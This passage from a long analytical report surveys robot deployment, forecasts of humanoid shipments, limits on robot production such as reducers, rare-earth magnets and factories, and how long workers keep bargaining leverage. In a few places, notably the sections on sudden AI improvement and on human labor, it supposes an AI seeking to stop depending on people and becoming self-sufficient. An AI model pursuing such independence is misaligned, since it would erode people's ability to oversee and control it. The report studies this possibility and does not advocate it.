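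Ports have automated lifting more fully than lashing, which means securing containers so they do not shift at sea. Dockers handle heavy steel rods in narrow gaps between stacks and tighten them by hand. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and Binder suggests that a robot could clamp itself in place to get the same advantage. That seems possible, but household robots that handle shirts and peanut butter provide little evidence that machines could lash containers soon. A port without crane drivers could therefore still need dockers before a ship could sail.

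Line repair is harder still. The robot has to reach a damaged cable outdoors, often after a storm, and apply a lot of force without touching the wrong conductor. Binder imagines a boom lift with robot arms in place of the basket, but he treats it as a machine engineers could build rather than one already on sale. Much of the machinery for lifting and cutting already exists, but line crews provide the judgment and handling between those steps.

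In plant maintenance, AI may take over diagnosis well before it takes over repair. Sensors can detect a hot bearing, and software may identify the cause as accurately as an experienced mechanic. A person still has to remove the cover, free a rusted bolt and fit the new part. A plant could therefore need fewer experts but depend just as much on people who can do the manual work.

Delivery workers would also be hard to replace. Brooks has seen no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into an ordinary house. He also says that sidewalk food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery: someone to load the food, a customer to take it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble. Brooks has a commercial reason to be skeptical, because he runs a company whose wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoids for investors' money. He says his warehouse robots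 need no remote operators, which suggests that a more specialized robot can sometimes make an employer less dependent on people than a more general one.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee thinks both are inadequate and emphasizes hands, durability and the cost of repair.

Physical Intelligence tried two AI models on Holson's challenges. The model without previous training on robot data completed none of the tasks and got an average of 9% of the way through, while the model with that training succeeded 52% of the time. Better software made a large difference on these tasks. But software alone could not have solved two of the hardest ones, because the company's grippers were physically unable to do them. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and peeling an orange required a tool.

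Robot software seems to lack data more than computing power. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robot manipulation use only about 1% as much computing power in training as leading AI models in other fields. Companies can collect more data by putting more robots to work, but if Brooks is right about touch, robots without good sensors will collect data that leaves out what they most need to learn.

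The two limits also affect each other. Binder points out that companies have had little reason to build strong, weatherproof, general-purpose robot bodies while no software could make good use of them. Better AI could make such bodies worth designing, and might help design them. Until then, the weakness of today's humanoids does not show how hard better ones would be to build.

Robots are probably limited more by intelligence than by hardware in driving, packing and routine factory work, where existing machines can already make most of the necessary movements. In line repair, lashing and maintenance in old plants, hardware may be just as limiting. Workers in the first group could lose their leverage suddenly, perhaps in the middle of a strike, because a software update can improve every suitable robot an employer owns overnight. A mechanic whose job would require a robot with a stronger arm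 or a more sensitive hand would have more warning, because someone would first have to build and deliver that hardware.

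## How many robots are deployed, and how forecasts have fared

Factories around the world were operating 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association. Humanoid robots are much rarer. Estimates for 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 20,000, and most went to laboratories, training centers and shows.

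### Where industrial robots work

About 72% of the industrial robots that China installed in 2025 went to makers of electronics, cars, metal products and machinery, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Most robots in these industries weld, lift or assemble in fixed positions, so they could not replace a power-line crew that walked out.

Mobile robots matter more to a logistics network. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Transport robots can take over carrying from warehouse staff, but technicians then have more machines to repair.

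People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. The world average is 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, and even South Korea, which has the highest figure, has only about one robot for every nine employees. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate it would double in about eight years and grow by roughly 30% over a three-year union contract.

### Why counts of humanoids differ

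The IFR's total for 2025, about 7,000, is the lowest. *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (The Business Times, 2026) explains that the total covers only humanoids sold for industrial and professional use, which excludes those sold to consumers and armed forces. To qualify, a robot must look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, but it doesn't need legs.

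The market research firm Omdia counted 13,317 humanoid robots, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid robots the first steps in the factory* (2026). The bank UBS put the figure at 18,600, according to From the Trenches World Report's *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026), which reposts an article about the bank's research. UBS credits the two largest makers, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree, with about 5,000 robots each. Together they shipped more than the IFR's entire total, so the IFR must have left out many of their robots, perhaps because consumers bought them or because people operated them remotely.

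The higher totals probably differ mainly in how they count smaller companies. IT Brief Australia reports that IDC, another research firm, lists seven that each shipped between 400 and about 1,000 humanoids. A research firm that missed a few of these, or defined a humanoid more strictly, could easily reach a total several thousand lower. Some firms also count robots when they leave the production line, and others when they reach a customer. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026) gives the research firm Interact Analysis's figure of more than 20,000 produced.

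Counts for the first half of 2026 vary almost as much. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at over 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's count as nearly 25,000. The lowest count is from Smart Analytics Global, cited by GDN Online (2026), and the highest is from Frost & Sullivan, cited in World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). The table also includes 2025 figures from IDC, as reported by CGTN (2026), and from Counterpoint, as reported by Robotics and Automation News (2026).

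| Counted by | What it counts | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | Sales for industrial and professional use | About 7,000 | No figure |
| Omdia | Shipments | 13,317 | No figure |
| Counterpoint | Installations in 2025, shipments in 2026 | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipments | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| UBS | Shipments | 18,600 | No figure |
| Interact Analysis | Production | Over 20,000 | No figure |
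| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments | No figure | About 19,100 |
| Frost & Sullivan | Sales | No figure | 36,000 |

Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, bringing its total for the first nine months of 2026 to over 38,000, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The firms disagree about how many robots have shipped, but they all agree that shipments are growing very fast.

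### What buyers do with humanoids

By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data production. In data production, people typically guide robots through tasks to record examples for training AI. About 19% went to services such as greeting and guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 robots.

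IDC's figures are similar. Research and education, shows, and government data centers together took about 69% of shipments in that half-year, down from 83.8% in 2025. But TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The disagreement may be mostly about labels. If a shopping center rents a robot to dance for customers, one firm might count that as entertainment and another as commercial use.

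Robots that reach a factory may not do much useful work. Interact Analysis estimates that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials that relied on subsidies, strategic investors or supply-chain partners. The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said carmakers were each testing a single-digit, or sometimes double-digit, number of robots in their plants. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

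Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places that serve the public. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026, while factory and warehouse projects remain at the trial stage. Robots that welcome theme park visitors would be of little use to an employer facing a strike.

### Forecasts and what happened

Companies, banks and researchers have been predicting robot numbers for years, and many of the target dates have passed. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts and several from the IFR. The 2026 outcomes for humanoids include data no later than the end of September.

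| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, 2011 | A million robots in its factories within three years | About 40,000 in China by 2016 |
| IFR, 2015 | 400,000 industrial robots installed in 2018 | 422,000 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | No service, and Ford gave up its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| IFR, 2017 | 521,000 industrial robots installed in 2020 | 384,000 |
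| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| IFR, 2018 | 630,000 industrial robots installed in 2021 | 517,000 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020 | None that year, and a small service with employees on board in 2025 |
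| IFR, 2021 | 435,000 industrial robots installed in 2021 | 517,000 |
| Musk, January 2025 | Several thousand of Tesla's Optimus humanoids built in 2025 | A few hundred shipped at most |
| IFR, 2025 | 575,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 | Over 600,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, January 2026 | 14,000 humanoids shipped by China in 2026 | Over 19,000 in China in the first half alone |
| UBS, 2026 | Demand for 30,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026 | Over 38,000 shipped in nine months |
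| Bank of America, 2026 | 90,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026 | Over 38,000 in nine months |
| AgiBot, July 2026 | 40,000 to 50,000 of its own robots shipped in 2026 | About 14,000 humanoids in nine months |

Foxconn, which assembles phones and other electronics, missed its target for installing robots by about 96%, even two years after its deadline. Its chairman, Terry Gou, announced the plan while Chinese wages were rising quickly. Whatever his reasons, such an announcement can affect bargaining even if no robots arrive. If workers believe that machines will replace them within three years, they may accept lower pay now to keep their jobs, which would have been a mistake at Foxconn.

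Tesla has repeatedly missed Musk's targets for Optimus. The outcome in the table is Omdia's estimate, as reported by Fortune (2026). IDC still classed the robot as being in internal testing. In 2024, Musk hoped Tesla would be making Optimus in large numbers for other companies in 2026. He has since said the robot will not go on sale to the public until the end of 2027, according to NDTV (2026).

The IFR's forecasts have been much more accurate, but they have still had sizable errors. Installations in 2020 were 26% below its 2017 forecast, and installations in 2021 were 19% above a forecast it made well into that year. The COVID-19 pandemic explains part of both errors, because orders fell in 2020 and then rebounded. Demand may be exceeding the IFR's forecast again. The IFR expects installations to grow by 9% in 2026, but American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands*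 (2026) reports that manufacturers in the United States and Canada ordered 24.8% more robots in the third quarter than a year earlier.

Brooks was much closer than Musk on driverless cars for several years, but he overestimated how long an ordinary taxi service would take. His prediction was about the service passengers would get, and on a plain reading Waymo provided it eight years earlier than he predicted, though he might object that its cars still rely on human helpers. In the same list, he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, which may well prove right.

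Adding up the hits and misses in this table would be a mistake. Brooks usually gave the earliest year in which something could happen, while Musk promised things by a certain date, so Brooks could be wrong only by being too pessimistic and Musk only by being too optimistic. Forecasts also often become famous because they failed.

### Shipments and useful work

Morgan Stanley's forecast for China was too low, which would have surprised anyone who had followed Foxconn or Tesla. According to NDTV, the bank raised its January figure of 14,000 humanoids to 28,000 and then to 50,000 by about the middle of the year. In April, TrendForce forecast in *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) that Chinese output would nearly double, but IDC found that first-half shipments in China were more than five times those of a year earlier. UBS's most optimistic case for 2026 was 40,000 worldwide,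 and shipments had almost reached that by September.

These errors suggest that forecasters may underestimate shipments and overestimate useful work. The clearest example is Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, which predicted in January 2026 that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's robots. Counterpoint now expects over 50,000 shipments in 2026. Adding the 16,000 from 2025 gives about 66,000, so the total could pass 100,000 even if shipments fell in 2027. But manufacturing and logistics together took only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within a year or so to meet the forecast.

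Shipments of humanoids can grow fast while the robots remain poor workers, because most buyers do not yet need them to justify their price by doing a worker's job. A university wants to experiment with the robot, a data center wants recordings of its movements, and a theme park wants visitors to look at it. Government support in China and falling prices also add to demand. The average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, according to IDC.

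The pattern has several exceptions. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments for 2026 would require 52,000 more in the last three months of the year. AgiBot's target was also far too high if it covered only humanoids. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the company expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units, which may include other kinds of robot. By September it had made only 20,000 humanoids in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBS underestimated shipments but correctly expected few robots to do even simple tasks by themselves outside entertainment and training.

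Whether forecasters are predicting their own company's numbers seems to explain the errors in shipment forecasts about as well as any general rule. Foxconn, Tesla and AgiBot all overestimated their own numbers. Most outside analysts underestimated shipments in 2026, but that is one year in one young market, and their errors are not independent because they watch the same few Chinese companies.

There is even less evidence on how much useful work humanoids do, because nobody publishes a worldwide count of the hours they work or the jobs they finish without help. The share of robots going to each type of buyer is a poor substitute, because a robot in a car plant may spend the day moving boxes or may only be shown to visitors.

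### What forecasters expect now

In most current forecasts, humanoid shipments rise to between 500,000 and 1.2 million a year around 2030. Every forecaster in the table has a financial interest in robots or in the demand for information about them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 806,000 industrial robots installed in 2029 | Represents the robot industry |
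| Counterpoint | 72% of humanoids installed in 2027 go to logistics, manufacturing and carmakers | Advises technology companies |
| Morgan Stanley | China ships 446,000 humanoids a year by 2030 | Can earn fees from robot companies and from trading their shares |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 humanoids in 2030 | Sells market research |
| IDC | Over 750,000 humanoids in 2030 | Sells market data to robot makers and buyers |
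| Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 | Can earn fees from robot companies and from trading their shares |
| Omdia | Over 1 million humanoids a year by the early 2030s | Sells market research |
| Interact Analysis | Over 700,000 humanoids for real-world use in 2035 | Sells market research |

In its invitation to take part in a survey of humanoid robots, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) tells suppliers that its statistics will help them in marketing and in negotiations with investors. That gives the IFR a reason to welcome a growing market, but its forecasts have been too low about as often as too high.

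Forecasters' financial interests don't predict which of them will be most optimistic. Interact Analysis and IDC both sell research on robots, yet Interact Analysis expects no commercial turning point until after 2032. UBS raised its forecasts for the next five years in September 2026 but still expects no "electric-car moment" for humanoids before 2030, according to Sina's *瑞银：人形机器人现曙光，但AI赋能传统机器人先落地* (2026). A bank can also attract clients by being more cautious than its rivals.

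The forecasts differ less than they appear to, because Interact Analysis counts only robots in real-world use, whereas IDC also includes those that dance, teach and collect data. If most humanoids were still used for those purposes in 2030, IDC's figure of 750,000 would be consistent with a turning point after 2032.

How quickly the forecasts change is a better sign of how uncertain they are. In April 2026, IDC (2026) forecast 510,000 humanoid shipments for 2030, and by September it had raised that by about half, to roughly 750,000. If 50,000 humanoids ship in 2026, reaching the new figure would require shipments to double about once a year. That is slower than in 2026, when shipments roughly tripled, but few industries have kept doubling every year for long.

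Even 750,000 robots would equal only about 3% of the 22.6 million people who work in electricity. If each could work around the clock as well as a person, they could do the work of about 3 million people, or 14%. The humanoids that companies ship now are far less capable than that.

### If AI suddenly gets much better

These forecasts come from a period when robot software improved too slowly for most manual jobs. Ford and Tesla missed their dates largely because driverless cars could not handle enough unusual situations. If AI enabled robots to handle unusual situations in repair work, the usual advice to discount promises of useful work would become misleading, perhaps within months. Brooks's taxi prediction was similarly too pessimistic.

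Some delays would remain even with excellent software. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it took more than five years to reach ten other American cities. It had to buy and equip cars, set up depots, test its service in each place and satisfy regulators. Better AI might speed up the testing, but Waymo would still need a depot in each city to charge the cars. A power company that bought repair robots would probably have similar problems.

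The number of existing robots would also limit the initial effect of a sudden improvement in software. Roughly 66,000 humanoids will have shipped in 2025 and 2026, many of them small models meant for shows and classrooms. If shipments then doubled every year, the total would reach about 1.5 million by the end of 2030, minus any that had worn out. The same software update could therefore put more than 20 times as many humanoids to work in 2030 as in 2026. Robots that do nothing useful yet are still worth counting if their bodies are strong enough for the jobs that strikers leave.

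The 5 million industrial robots would gain less from such an update. Better software could let an arm in a car plant handle more kinds of parts, but the arm would still be bolted to the factory floor.

Past sales also reflect what ordinary buyers could afford. An employer expecting a strike, or an AI trying to stop depending on people, might order robots that would never pay for themselves in normal times. None of the forecasts in the table accounts for such a buyer. If factories could fill a large enough order, shipment forecasts would miss by much more than they have recently.

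## What limits the production of robots

An employer or an AI that wanted a hundred thousand repair robots before a strike would have to wait while someone built them, because each robot takes metal, motors and factory space, however good its software. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly output could rise if robots became able to do most manual work. It assumes that money is no obstacle and that people run the factories. It does not account for robots helping to build more robots.

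They approach the question by comparing robots with industries that grew quickly after a sudden rise in demand, working out how long new factories would take, and checking how many robots the world's supply of parts could support. The table gives their estimates for a surge in demand at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
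| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million the central estimate |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | No estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from comparable industries alone |

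The margins of error are wide. Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well. The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor basis for forecasts, because production started from almost nothing and few buyers needed the robots for work.

### Growth in other industries

US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it mobilized, so mobilization raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks, the factor was about 1.4.

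Denain and Rivière apply this range to humanoids. They assume that the current boom slows until output doubles every nine months (about 2.5-fold growth a year), and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. A surge in demand would then raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Three years later, factories would be making roughly 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year.

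Robot production could grow faster than this comparison suggests, because robots that could replace most manual workers might be worth far more than any product on the list, which would give manufacturers more money and more reason to remove obstacles. It could also grow more slowly, because the wartime industries on the list had help from governments that could redirect whole industries. Even with government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Makers of small military drones for the war in Ukraine began in workshops and reached more than two million a year, but a small drone is much simpler than a humanoid. The list also consists mostly of industries that are well known because they grew fast.

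### Factories

Tesla's Shanghai factory began trial production of cars eight months after construction started. Denain and Rivière put the likely time to build a factory at six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and at two years or more in most Western countries. A Western company could save time by converting a car plant. Ford converted one in Louisville, Kentucky, to make electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

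Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or around 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate is based on RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and is meant to make 10,000 robots a year, and the estimate assumes it will reach 60% of that target. It currently makes 150 to 500 a year. At that rate, making 10 million would take 12 to 40 times as much space as estimated, although RoboFab's low output may reflect a lack of orders rather than a lack of space. Car factories produce about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate assumes for humanoids, which makes the estimate more believable.

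### Inside a humanoid

Most of the parts that could run short are in a humanoid's joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. A reducer, a compact gearbox, slows the rotation and increases the torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Planetary roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and torque sensors measure the torque on it.

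| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get every such part in the world, although other industries need them too. On the other hand, public data on screws, sensors, encoders and motors are scarce, so Denain and Rivière think their figures for those parts are probably too low.

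The humanoid in their estimate has six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type would limit production to 500,000 robots a year. It also makes about 12 million strain wave reducers, which are small enough for wrists. The estimated limit of a million humanoids from that supply implies that each robot uses 12. If each of the robot's 22 reducers has its own motor, the estimated limit for servo motors implies that the world makes about 100 million of them a year.

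Japanese companies are the established makers of reducers, but Chinese rivals accept lower profits, invest heavily and work close to the robot makers they supply. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometers, but unlike chips they don't require clean rooms. Current expansion plans would at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for about 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. After a surge in demand, output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million a year.

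Robots with better hands would use up the supply of reducers faster. The robot in the estimate has fairly simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If enough companies followed that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and many would be much smaller than those for other joints. Robots may need such hands to replace turbine mechanics, though they can pack boxes without them.

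Bearings, cameras and batteries are unlikely to run short. Factories make tens of billions of bearings a year and batteries with a total capacity of 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If each humanoid had a two-kilowatt-hour battery, 10 million of them would need 1% of a year's battery output.

The supply of chips is harder to judge. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer series behind his article, uses an estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second can match a human brain. If so, a server with eight AI processors could run about 30 robots, and 10 million robots working at once would need about 2.7 million processors. But plausible estimates for the brain span a factor of 10,000, so robots might need a trivial number of chips or more than anyone could make.

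### Magnets and export licenses

Powerful small motors usually contain magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of 17 metals known as rare earths. Magnets in motors that run hot also need a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to keep their strength.

A humanoid robot needs about 4.5 kg of rare-earth magnets, and China has 90% of the market, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi*. The article draws on an analysis that promotes an American company building a rival supply chain, so the figures warrant some caution.

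The world's current output of neodymium magnets could probably support the first few million humanoids. An analyst quoted in Ekonomim's *Robot üretimindeki artış metal kıtlığı nedeniyle yavaşlayabilir* calculated that 10 billion humanoids would take more than 100 times the current yearly output. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would use more than a tenth of each year's magnets.

Dysprosium may run short sooner. It makes up 2% to 4% of a heat-resistant magnet and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so a company that wants more dysprosium also has to mine far more of the others than anyone will buy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that a rich enough economy could pay for the extra mining and store or throw away the surplus. Companies could also use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but store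 only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. These would make motors heavier, which would be a bigger problem for a walking robot than for an arm bolted to the floor.

China's government can cause a shortage of rare earths much faster than geological scarcity can. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets made with them. CursDeGuvernare reports that within weeks, Elon Musk told investors that the rules had affected production of Optimus.

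On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader controls that covered five more rare earths and the equipment used to process rare earths and make magnets (O Povo, *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos*, 2025). Foreign companies would also have needed Chinese permission to export goods from other countries if Chinese rare-earth materials made up more than 0.1% of the goods.

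After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, China suspended the October controls for a year. The April licenses stayed in force, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. On November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The two countries' trade truce expires the same day, and they were still negotiating an extension in late November, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A separate suspension until January 27 covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defense systems.

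The licenses let China favor some customers over others. Its magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but it held back supplies to the United States and, from January, restricted those to Japan (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*). In August, 512 tonnes went to the United States, 13% less than a year earlier (MiningMX, 2026, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*). At 4.5 kg of magnets per robot, even that would supply about 114,000 humanoids a month if nobody else needed the magnets. For now, a delayed license is therefore a bigger risk to an American robot maker than a world shortage.

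### Converting car factories

Benjamin Todd is much more optimistic about output. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he estimates that converted car factories could be making about a billion robots a year, perhaps in less than five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. If factories could convert half of that capacity by weight to humanoids of about 80 kg each, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

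Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. The presses that form a car's body panels can't cut gears for a robot's wrist. One of his readers objects that factories depend on several layers of suppliers and that a robot's many joints need precise assembly and calibration. The reader thinks this would take 20 years, which is only a guess, but the problem with parts is real. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 2,000 times the current world output of those reducers.

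Todd says that a particular part could hold up production. He also calculates that if companies could not use car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. To do it in five, output would have to double about every 3.6 months. He expects advanced AI to make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past, though this is also a guess.

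### Robots that build robots

Forethought estimates that once AI-directed robots can do all the physical work of making more robots, their number would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Two calculations support this estimate.

One estimate is based on how quickly American manufacturing could double its own equipment and buildings. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all that value went into new equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years (5.4/2.6). The calculation ignores the cost of human labor, but Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for that. It also expects that better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, but this gain is speculative and the two-year figure excludes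 it.

The other calculation concerns how soon a humanoid could pay for a copy of itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for a copy in five months.

That is too fast, because the $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory's cost. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and the robots would have to earn enough to pay for the new factories within a year. The factory's share of each robot's cost would then be ten times as high.

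If a factory had to pay for itself in two years, the factory cost per robot would be five times as high. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory costs, the total would be $500,000, and the robot would earn $480,000 in that time, so two years is roughly long enough. Building factories quickly also costs extra, but this matters little at two years. Forethought puts the corrected doubling time at one to two years, or a year or less if AI also replaces expensive engineers and managers. It trusts this calculation less than the other, and its appendix gives a looser final estimate of "a few years."

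### The whole economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion* extends the first of these calculations to 398 American industries. It works out the fastest rate at which they could all grow together if robots and AI did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made.

In a simplified version of the model with one industry, suppose machines worth $100 make $60 worth of new machines a year, after replacing those that wear out. If the new machines start work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in (ln 2)/0.6, or about 1.2 years. The full model also calculates how much each industry, such as steel, machinery or construction, would have to supply to the others.

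| Costs and delays included so far | Doubling time with plants running as now | Doubling time with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume about half the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

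The result resembles Forethought's, but it is not independent confirmation, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its manufacturing calculation.

Machinery also accounts for 17% of output in the model's economy, compared with 1.1% of American output now. Binder estimates that in moving from today's economy to this one, total production would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four. Robot output, however, could rise from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and factories might employ more people during the boom than they do now.

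Figures for whole industries can also fail to show a shortage of one part. Precision reducers are a tiny fraction of the machinery industry, so the model could show machinery growing quickly while humanoid makers waited for reducers. The model is therefore a better guide to growth over many years than over the first few.

The model also can't predict whether people would choose to grow this fast. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. Binder argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest, and that if one country banned the robots, another would profit from them. That is a good reason to expect some country to try, but a country that allowed the robots would still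 have to wait just as long for parts.

### From 50,000 humanoids a year to 10 million

Humanoid makers are on course to ship about 50,000 robots in 2026. To make 10 million a year, they would have to increase output 200-fold. That would take about 7.6 years if output doubled every year (ln 200/ln 2), or about 4.8 years if it tripled every year (ln 200/ln 3).

| Year | Output if it doubles every year | Output if it triples every year |
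|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | About 4 million |
| 2031 | 1.6 million | About 12 million |
| 2034 | 12.8 million | Over 300 million |

Reducer makers' current plans would meet demand on the slower path until at least 2030. On the faster path, humanoid makers would need more reducers by 2030 than those plans provide, so suppliers would have to start building extra capacity a year or two earlier. The last figure for the faster path is a reason not to extend that path far past 10 million. Reaching the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, 10 million by the end of 2030, would require output to grow about 3.7-fold a year for three years after 2027.

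Yearly output is smaller than the number of robots in use. By the time output reached 10 million humanoids a year, companies would have made about 20 million in total on the slower path, or 15 million on the faster one, including any that had worn out.

Until robots can build robots, this growth depends on people who could refuse to work. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Many more people would make the parts. A strike at a large reducer plant could hold up assembly at every company it supplied, and the technicians who install and test production lines could delay the start of production at a new factory. Assembly workers would be easier to replace, since most of their jobs need no advanced skills and AI guidance could shorten the training.

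A strike at a robot factory would stop new deliveries, but robots already in use would keep working. Many of the strikers would be in China, far from the technicians and dockers whose jobs the robots threatened. During a boom, the factory workers could use their leverage to win higher pay for themselves, and a robot maker with a long list of orders could easily afford the raise.

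## How long human labor could remain necessary

Even if factories are making millions of robots a year in the 2030s, people will not lose their leverage all at once. Crane drivers might lose theirs while turbine mechanics still have plenty. Some years later, AI might need so little human work that people in general could no longer earn as good a living as before. AI might become self-sufficient only after that. A forecast of when one of these changes will happen is therefore a poor way to estimate when the others will.

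### Three dates

Workers in an occupation lose their leverage when an AI-run system can do without them for longer than they can afford to stay off work. This may happen before any robot can do the job, for instance if novices following the AI's instructions through earpieces can do it well enough.

In Mohseni's model, workers as a whole lose the protection of being needed when the AI's independence, θ, passes the limit (0.8 in the worked case). The AI may keep hiring people after that, but it will not pay enough to keep them as well off as they were before AI.

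AI becomes self-sufficient when it could keep multiplying with no people at all.

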